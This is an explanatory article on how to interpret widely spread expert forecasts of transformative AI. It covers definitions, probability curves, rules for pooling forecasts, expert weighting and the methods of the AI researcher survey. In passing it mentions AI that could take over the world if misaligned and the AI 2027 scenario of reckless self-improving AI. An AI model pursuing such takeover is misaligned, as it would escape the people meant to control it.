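# Reading expert forecasts of transformative AI when the experts disagree widely

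## What a forecast of transformative AI says, and how to read its spread

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of when it, or something close to it, will arrive, and policymakers consult them when they plan. The estimates differ widely. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined answers did not reach a 50% chance of machines being able to do every human occupation until 2116.

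News reports usually reduce such answers to a median, the year with half of the probability on each side. To judge how much that year tells them, readers need to know what event the forecasters had in mind, how unsure each of them was and how far they disagreed. The forecasts come from one-time surveys of AI researchers, from repeated surveys of the same experts, and from models and individual forecasts that give a full set of probabilities. Experiments on question wording help show how much to trust these forecasts, as does the record of earlier ones.

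### What event the forecasters have in mind

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Readers tend to underestimate the size of the change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world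 war.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most cognitive work, but each study defines it more precisely in its own way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, also requires robotic skills. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because it leaves out long-running independent work and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

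Two further terms come from the researcher survey. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so either threshold could be passed while people are still widely employed. HLMI was a far lower bar in an older survey, where it meant machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

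Forecasts of these thresholds are not directly comparable. In February 2026 the Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of their version of AGI by 2033, while the surveyed researchers had given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 14-year gap comes partly from a difference of opinion, partly from the two and a half years between the forecasts, and partly from the two groups forecasting different things. Nobody can tell from the two medians alone how much each contributes.

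Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right. No fixed lag converts one date into the other. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories trailed adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. Better definitions would resolve only some of the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also note that coworkers with similar educations and the same evidence still frequently disagree about both timing and risk.

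### One forecaster's curve

A forecaster who takes uncertainty seriously divides 100% of probability among the possible years instead of naming one. This division is called a probability distribution over years. Adding up the shares from today through a given year gives the probability that transformative AI has arrived by then, and a plot of this running total is called the cumulative curve. The curve starts near zero and can only rise or stay level.

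The same curve also gives the year for any probability. The year in which the curve reaches 25% on the vertical axis is the 25th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. The interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and holds the middle half of the probability. Many forecasters instead quote an 80% range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

Two other summaries are common. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. In a symmetrical distribution with one peak, the mode, median and mean are the same. Forecasts of transformative AI are lopsided, because the event cannot happen before today but may be centuries away. The mode is typically early, the median some way after it, and the mean later still.

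*Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo to show why the spread matters in practice. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was forecasting when AI would equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. An official who planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome that Kokotajlo gave about a one in three chance.

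Ord complains that listeners who hear "four years" take it to mean something like three to five. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have since changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is another threshold, reached roughly when a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had put the 50% mark for it just before 2029.

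### Five forecasters, and two kinds of spread

Suppose five people forecast the same event, and each reports only their own median wait: 4, 10, 20, 40 and 150 years. The median of the five answers is 20 years, and the interquartile range is 10 to 40. The mean is 44.8 years, longer than four of the five people expect, because the 150-year answer pulls it up. If that answer had been 1,500 years, the mean would be 314.8 years, but the median and the interquartile range would not change.

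Real surveys contain answers like that. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw replies of researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI. The median reply was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. A few enormous answers can produce means like these, which represent almost nobody's view.

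The median, interquartile range and mean of the five answers don't show how unsure any one forecaster is. The same five medians, and so the same summary numbers, could come from a confident group or a doubtful one. Suppose each forecaster in the confident group is nearly certain, allowing a year's error either way, while each in the doubtful group gives a 25% chance that the wait will be less than half their median and a 25% chance that it will be more than double. In the confident group, nobody thinks the event could happen within two years. In the doubtful group, the forecaster with the 4-year median gives that a 25% chance, and the one with the 20-year median gives a 25% chance to a wait of more than 40 years. This difference would matter to a government deciding whether to act this year.

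Personal uncertainty is the width of one forecaster's distribution, and disagreement is the difference between forecasters' distributions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by asking experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. When they asked what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, which shows disagreement. The median answer was 9% for the 25th percentile and 28% for the 75th, which indicates personal uncertainty. The two ranges are similar only by coincidence. If the experts came to agree on a median, the 9-to-30 range would shrink to a point even if every one of them remained uncertain.

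Charts of survey results sometimes show another band, a confidence interval around the group average. It shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. This band was narrower in the 2023 researcher survey than in the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because the sample was larger, not because the respondents agreed more.

Ord argues that forecasters should be less certain when their peers disagree with them. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, and that belief will often be false. The argument assumes that the others are equally well informed, so a forecaster with better evidence has less reason to widen their forecast.

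Adamczewski advises against reporting the median year alone and suggests wording that shows both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. With the task and occupation questions merged, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. Combining many distributions into one curve requires a pooling rule, and the choice of rule changes the result.

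### Room for "never"

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that the event never happens has a cumulative curve that levels off at 80%. That forecast has no mean year, because "never" has no date to average. Substituting 500 or 50,000 years for "never" makes the mean depend on which number is chosen. The median still exists as long as "never" has less than half of the probability. The same is true for a group. If the forecaster who said 150 years had said "never", the median of the five answers would still be 20 years, but if three of the five had said "never", there would be no median year.

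In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. A headline of "AGI by 2050" leaves out that assumption. Someone who held exactly these views would put the overall chance by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, in about 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between the published points. This is only an illustration, because the published medians summarize separate answers from many people. The remaining 20% covers "never", arrival after 2100, and a future in which the panelists cannot agree whether AGI has arrived.

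### Two senses of optimism

People call forecasters optimists for expecting advanced AI to arrive early, and also for expecting it to turn out well, but these are separate opinions. Ord observes that AI boosters and people worried about human extinction both talk a lot about short timelines. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a company recklessly sets off self-improving AI, with advanced AI arriving early and turning out badly. Someone else may expect advanced AI to take fifty years and turn out very well, or to take a long time and turn out badly.

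Readers therefore can't infer from an expert's forecast date whether that expert expects a good outcome. In the spring 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which readers couldn't have inferred from the experts' median year for AGI. The two opinions can still influence each other. Ord urges governments to hedge against early arrival because he thinks the world would be least prepared then, and this gives someone who expects AI soon a reason to be more pessimistic about the outcome. Someone else might accept the same date and expect the preparation to be good enough.

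## Ways of combining many forecasts into one

Each forecaster in a group has their own cumulative curve. To publish one curve for the group, a researcher must choose a pooling rule, and the choice can make the reported chance of early arrival several times higher or lower. The researcher can average the probabilities for each year, take their median, average the years at which the forecasters reach each probability, or average the odds for each year.

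A small example shows how these rules differ. Suppose three experts forecast the wait for transformative AI. The early expert's median is 5 years, the middle expert's is 20 and the late expert's is 80. Each forecast is a lognormal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a normal bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Each expert's 80% range therefore runs from their median divided by 3.6 to their median times 3.6, which is 1.4 to 18 years for the early expert and 22 to 288 years for the late expert. The experts are equally unsure in proportional terms and differ only in their medians.

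In the formulas below, F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the experts' probabilities that transformative AI arrives within t years, and n is the number of experts. For t = 5, the three experts' probabilities are 50%, 8.3% and 0.28%.

### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is the plain mean of the experts' probabilities for each year:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

In the example, averaging the experts' probabilities gives a 19.5% chance of arrival within 5 years. The median is 20 years, because the experts' probabilities of arrival by then are 91.7%, 50% and 8.3%, which average to 50%. The 80% range is very wide, from about 3 to 145 years.

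*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the linear pool, an average of the experts' probabilities, as exactly right when one expert has the correct model, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is which. The sensible forecast then weights each expert's probability by the chance that the expert has the correct model, which is how the linear pool is calculated.

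Answers of exactly 0% or 100% cause no difficulty, and with n experts, no single answer can move the pool by more than 1/n. But the pool hardly responds to the difference between a small probability and a tiny one. If the late expert lowered their answer from 0.28% to zero, the pooled chance would only fall from 19.5% to 19.4%.

The linear pool also allows an exact split between personal uncertainty and disagreement. Let expert i's distribution for the logarithm of the wait have mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let μ be the average of the experts' means. Then:

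pooled variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ)²

This is the law of total variance. Drawing a wait from the pool is the same as picking an expert at random and then drawing from that expert's distribution. The average squared value of the draw is the average of σᵢ² + μᵢ². Subtracting μ² leaves the two terms above, which are the average of the experts' own variances and the variance of their means. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for pooling expert judgments, computes the pool's mean and standard deviation directly from the experts' figures in this way.

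In the example, each expert's variance in logs is 1, so the average is 1. The log means are 1.386 apart (the logarithm of 4), and their variance is 1.28. The pooled variance is therefore 2.28, and disagreement accounts for 56% of it. That share depends on the scale. If the wait is measured in plain years instead, disagreement accounts for only 21%, because the late expert's long tail dominates the experts' own variances. A published share therefore means little unless its scale is stated, and a forecast with any probability on "never" has no finite variance in either scale. Repeated expert panels have measured such shares for real forecasts.

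### Taking the median

A researcher can instead take the middle value of the experts' probabilities for each year. In the example, the middle expert always gives the middle probability, so the pooled curve is the same as that expert's curve. It gives an 8.3% chance of arrival within 5 years, a median of 20 years and an 80% range of about 6 to 72 years.

Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski relied on this property when choosing the median for a reanalysis of the AI researcher survey, and believed it was probably a theorem but didn't prove it. There is a short proof for any odd number of continuous, strictly increasing curves.

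Suppose there are 2m + 1 curves. For any probability p, let t be the median of the years in which the curves reach p.

- At least m + 1 curves reach p in year t or earlier. Since the curves rise, each of these stands at p or higher in year t.
- At least m + 1 curves reach p in year t or later, so each of these stands at p or lower in year t.

Therefore, at least m + 1 of the 2m + 1 probabilities for year t are p or higher, and at least m + 1 are p or lower, so their median is p. This means every point on the median-of-years curve lies on the median-of-probabilities curve. Since the median of strictly increasing curves is also strictly increasing, the two curves are the same.

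With an even number of experts, taking the median of their probabilities and taking the median of their years can give different results, because the usual median then averages the two middle values. If only the early and late experts took part, the pooled median would be 20 years using probabilities and 42.5 using years. Flat stretches in a forecast curve are also a problem, because no single year corresponds to the probability at which the curve levels off. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* also establishes that the two methods are equivalent, under its own conditions.

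The median still works when some people answer 0% or 100%, and it suits panels that collect only a few percentiles from each person. *Learning to forecast* (2022) pooled students' forecasts in a university course. It took the median of each percentile to compare with the mean, and noted that the median is less affected by outliers.

That robustness has a drawback, because a minority can hold any view without changing the result. The early expert could raise the chance of arrival within 5 years from 50% to 99%, and the pooled figure would stay at 8.3%. The median curve can also make a divided group look certain. If the three experts were each sure of their own date, the median curve would jump from 0% to 100% at 20 years, while the linear pool would rise in three steps, at 5, 20 and 80 years. The median curve generally shows roughly how uncertain a typical member is and leaves out much of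 the disagreement between members.

### Averaging the years

A third rule works sideways. For each probability p, it takes the years in which the experts' curves reach p and averages them:

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

Here Q₁(p) is the year in which the first expert's curve reaches p. Statisticians call these years quantiles, and they call the rule quantile averaging. In the example, the pooled median is 35 years, the average of the experts' medians of 5, 20 and 80 years. The pooled 80% range is 10 to 126 years, and the chance of arrival within 5 years is 2.6%.

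Quantile averaging works well when experts agree about the shape of the uncertainty and differ only in where they center it. It preserves that shape, whereas the linear pool can produce a shape that matches no expert's forecast. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two well-separated bell curves. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two humps, while averaging their quantiles gives a single hump between the original two.

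The single hump produced by quantile averaging may be the less faithful summary. If the three experts each had a log standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, quantile averaging would still give a median of 35 years, which lies outside all three experts' 80% ranges. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reproduce a proof that explains the effect. The slope of a quantile curve is one divided by the probability density, so the combined density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at that percentile. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. The combined density is therefore high mainly where the experts' densities are all high at the same percentile.

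A more basic problem for AI forecasts is that a few enormous answers pull the average far into the future, as they did in the researcher survey. A geometric mean of years, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root, reduces that pull. In the example, it reproduces the middle expert's curve. It still fails if anyone answers "never" or zero years.

### Averaging the odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds and takes the nth root:

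O(t) = (O₁(t) × O₂(t) × … × Oₙ(t))^(1/n), and F(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For arrival within 5 years, the three experts' odds are 1, 0.090 and 0.0028. The cube root of their product is 0.063, which converts to a probability of 5.9%. The pooled median is again 20 years, with an 80% range of 6.5 to 62 years.

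A single answer of 0% makes the product zero, so the pooled probability is zero whatever the other experts answer, and a single 100% forces it to 100%. If one expert answers 0% and another 100%, the result is undefined. Adamczewski found that many surveyed researchers had given such answers, so the rule was unusable without altering them. One remedy is to replace every extreme answer with a less extreme one, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement. Suppose the late expert gives 0% for arrival within 5 years. Replacing the zero with 1% makes the pooled chance 8.8%, while 0.1% makes it 4.3% and 0.01% makes it 2.0%.

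The rule also gives different answers depending on how a researcher divides up the future. Applied separately to the next 5 years, years 5 to 20, and everything later, it gives 5.9%, 26.2% and 50%, which add up to only 82%. Rescaling them to total 100% raises the chance for the first 5 years to 7.2%. As the periods get shorter, the rescaled result approaches the logarithmic pool, a geometric mean of the experts' densities. For these three experts, the pool is exactly the middle expert's curve, which gives an 8.3% chance within 5 years.

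The results for the three original forecasts are:

| Rule | Chance within 5 years | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 19.5% | 20 years | 3 to 145 years |
| Median | 8.3% | 20 years | 6 to 72 years |
| Mean of years | 2.6% | 35 years | 10 to 126 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.9% | 20 years | 6.5 to 62 years |

Three of the four rules give a median of 20 years, so reporting only the median would hide a more than threefold difference in the chance that transformative AI arrives within 5 years.

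The rules diverge even more over "never". The next table changes only the late expert's forecast.

| Rule | Late expert gives "never" 30% | Late expert is certain of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Curve levels off at 90% | Curve levels off at 67% |
| Median | Curve rises toward 100% | Curve rises toward 100% |
| Mean of years | No year for any probability above 70% | No year for any probability |
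| Geometric mean of odds | Curve rises toward 100% | 0% in every year |

Only the linear pool keeps each expert's probability of "never" in proportion.

### Probabilities or years

The statistical literature disagrees about whether to average probabilities or years. The main theoretical objection to averaging probabilities, known as linear pooling, is that the combined forecast is too wide when the experts are calibrated but their forecasts differ. Experts are calibrated if, for example, their 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved this result in general in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extending earlier results by Hora and by themselves.

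The proof uses the probability that each expert gave to an outcome at or below the one that occurred. For a calibrated expert, this number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The pool's number is the average of the experts' numbers. Averaging numbers that differ pulls the result toward the middle, so the variance of the pool's number is below 1/12. The truth therefore lands in the central part of the pooled curve too often for the pool to be calibrated.

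An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Two experts forecast the sum of two independent quantities drawn from the same bell curve, and each expert knows a different one. Both experts are perfectly calibrated, but the linear pool's 80% range contains the truth 96% of the time. Averaging their quantiles instead lowers this only to 93%.

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler defended averaging quantiles. They showed that the quantile average always has the same mean as the linear pool, which averages probabilities, but a lower variance. In the three-expert example, both means are 57.7 years, while the standard deviation is 116 years for the linear pool and 76 for the quantile average. They also tested both methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey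 of economists. The quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, attributes part of this to the quantile average's thinner tails. It also cites work by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when individual forecasts had large biases.

Research on experts in other fields has found the opposite. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which specialists had also answered questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of the studies and that of the equally weighted linear pool in 2.

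The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the experts differ in how overconfident they are. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem assumes calibrated experts. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. When individual ranges are too narrow, the extra width of a linear pool corrects some of the overconfidence, while a method that removes that width leaves the overconfidence in place. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice of method as an empirical question for each application and proposes averaging along a slanted line between the vertical and horizontal directions.

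Researchers with enough past outcomes can correct the width of a combined forecast directly. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes a method that averages the probabilities, then makes the resulting curve narrower or wider by an amount estimated from training data. Weather forecasters have thousands of past cases, but transformative AI has never happened, so nobody can estimate the right correction for it. Until somebody shows that AI forecasters' individual ranges are wide enough, the linear pool is the safer choice for planning because it keeps probability on the early and late years that a minority takes seriously.

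The median falls between these positions. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but experts forecasting AI may well be neither. Adamczewski preferred the median because it was convenient, and expressed very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

### The dispute over odds

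Supporters of the geometric mean of odds object that the linear pool, which averages probabilities, throws away information in extreme answers. In Adamczewski's example, two experts say 1% and 10%. The linear pool gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the linear pool hardly moves, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean of odds therefore gives much more influence to an expert who knows of a strong reason why something will not happen.

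They also point to a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose every expert agrees that new evidence doubles the odds. Doubling each expert's odds doubles their geometric mean, so the pooled forecast is the same whether updating comes before or after pooling. The linear pool lacks this property. In the three-expert example, when the odds of arrival within 5 years double, the linear pool gives 27.5% if the experts update before pooling and 32.7% if the researcher pools first.

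*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that a pooling rule should at least produce probabilities that sum to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every outcome should get one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then an outcome's probability depends on whether anyone asked about the others. The essay adds that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds without limit. It also argues that people who act on forecasts usually care about probabilities. If a 1% chance of a disaster is enough to justify preparing for it, an expert who says 3% deserves attention even when another says one in a billion.

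Readers of the essay offered counterexamples. In one, nine people estimate the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean of probabilities is about one in a hundred, which would make the tickets look worth buying. Another reader answered that in other cases the tenth person might be the only one who had looked up the facts. The estimates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which rule is right.

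Commenters also pointed to results from Metaculus, where the median and the average of log odds have consistently beaten the mean of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. These results are evidence against the linear pool for questions of that kind, but they transfer poorly to the AI researcher survey. Metaculus forecasters choose their questions and can revise their answers, and most resolved questions concern the near future. Many surveyed researchers gave answers of exactly 0% or 100% about events decades away, and they probably did not mean them literally. The linear pool gives such extreme answers no extra weight, which is an advantage here.

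### Weighting experts by their record

All the rules so far weight the experts equally, but changing the weights can affect the result as much as changing the rule. The linear pool's chance of arrival within 5 years rises to 31.7% if the early expert gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, and falls to 11.8% if the late expert gets the 60% instead.

Roger Cooke's Classical Model bases the weights on a test. The experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the researcher knows and they do not, usually by stating their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% above the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N seed questions, sₖ as the observed share in bin k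 and pₖ as the expected share, the test statistic is:

T = 2N × the sum over bins of sₖ log(sₖ / pₖ)

An expert's calibration score C is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score I is higher for narrower distributions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the rest get weight proportional to C × I.

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weights in 33 studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in 32. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. On a combined measure of accuracy and information, performance weighting then did better in 26 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. The advantage came from sharper forecasts, which carried about twice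 the information of the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions but were less statistically accurate. Cooke invented the method, and earlier checks by others gave mixed results. Clemen, for example, found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance.

Critics doubt that short tests can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo showed that a good expert can also look bad when seed answers share a common cause, because one surprise can push many of them the same way. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies,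 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Both problems are severe for AI. Seed questions about next year's benchmark scores, company revenues and chip sales all depend on the general pace of AI progress. A forecaster who expected rapid progress could do well on all of them in one fast year without being better at judging events twenty years away. A good short-term record is a reason to give a forecaster some weight, but not to ignore everyone else's long-range forecasts.

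### Shared evidence and separate pieces

The best rule also depends on why the forecasts differ. Gneiting and Ranjan note that, ideally, a researcher would combine the experts' information and make one forecast from all of it. In the earlier example, where two experts each knew one part of a sum, this would give the exact answer. None of the averaging rules gives it, even though each forecast reveals everything its expert knows. A researcher who understood the set-up could work out both parts from the centers of the two forecasts and add them. Real forecasts usually reveal much less of what the experts know.

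When experts hold separate pieces of evidence, the combined forecast can properly lie outside the range of their answers. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence against an event, and arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that cuts the odds to a third. Together the two pieces cut the odds to a ninth, so the right answer is 10%, although any average would give 25%. The starting point matters too. If both experts had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The general formula is:

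combined odds = starting odds × (O₁ / starting odds) × … × (Oₙ / starting odds)

When all the experts have the same evidence, this formula would count it several times. If they also interpret it in the same way, two forecasts of 25% justify a combined forecast of only 25%. If they interpret it differently and nobody can tell who is right, the lottery argument for averaging probabilities applies. In an intermediate case, some experts know everything that others know and more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watched the same stream of evidence up to different moments. The better-informed experts tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

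No rule for combining forecasts is reliable without some knowledge of how the experts' evidence overlaps. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, prove this with a case that amounts to two coin tosses. Each expert sees one fair coin, and the event happens if the coins differ. Each expert must say 50%, although the two coins together determine the answer. If there is no limit on how the evidence may combine, no rule for pooling medians or ranges has a better worst case than ignoring the experts and naming the midpoint of the possible outcomes.

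Better guarantees are possible if each expert's evidence adds no more value to a larger group than it would to a smaller one. Under this assumption, Song and colleagues find that the best worst-case rule for combining medians, for outcomes with fixed limits, starts at the midpoint between the limits and moves 1/n of the way toward the average of the experts' medians, where n is the number of experts. If three experts' medians for some percentage average 70%, the rule gives about 57%. The rule pulls so strongly toward the middle because it guards against the worst case. It does not carry over directly to arrival dates, which have no fixed upper limit.

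A researcher can also ask the experts for more than a forecast. Earlier work showed that, even under natural assumptions, no method of combining forecasts alone can guarantee better accuracy than following a randomly chosen expert. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking additional structured questions steadily reduces the error, and that enough of them make the best possible combination achievable. *Tell Me Why* (2025) studies incentives for experts to explain their forecasts, since explanations can reveal which evidence the experts share.

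Most AI forecasters draw on the same public papers, benchmarks and investment figures, and differ mainly in how they interpret them. Treating a hundred similar forecasts as independent findings would therefore produce far too much confidence. Employees of AI companies who have seen unreleased systems may be an exception, and their forecasts could deserve extra weight. But if a survey collects only dates, readers can't tell whether a forecast reflects private evidence or a different interpretation of the public evidence.

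## One-time surveys of AI researchers

The best-known collection of such dates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences. The 2047 and 2116 medians quoted earlier come from this survey. Each round surveys a new set of recent authors instead of following the same people over time.

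### Who answered

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of five top AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round went to a random half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, and 17% replied.

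AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large mailing. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a 2025 survey, got 4%.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply think like the people who don't. To keep the two groups alike, the organizers tried to prevent strong opinions about AI risk from affecting who took part, describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also ran a pilot, offering some people $50 and others nothing. Those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone.

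The organizers later looked up demographic details for many people who had not replied. Most groups had responded at similar rates. The main exceptions were women, who were about 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who were 84% as likely. Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

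Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the sample, but most of the forecasts came from people who had given the question limited thought.

Demographic checks cannot show what the other 85% believe. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. That bias could arise before invitations go out, because people who expect AI research to stall have less reason to make a career of it.

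### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of two question formats. Half stated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. Both formats gave three points on each respondent's cumulative probability curve. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

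The HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date does not account for possibilities such as a devastating war.

The researchers then dropped 568 of the 17,793 sets of answers about milestones because they were incomplete, and 555 because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative curve. They replaced "never" with 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the longest wait any other respondent gave. The choice of number matters little here because they average probabilities rather than years.

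Next, they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, which starts at zero and can have a long tail. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ, and its density at t years is:

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. If F is the cumulative curve and the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for waits of t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitting procedure looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

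(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. A gamma distribution with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years comes close, giving probabilities of about 10%, 50% and 88%.

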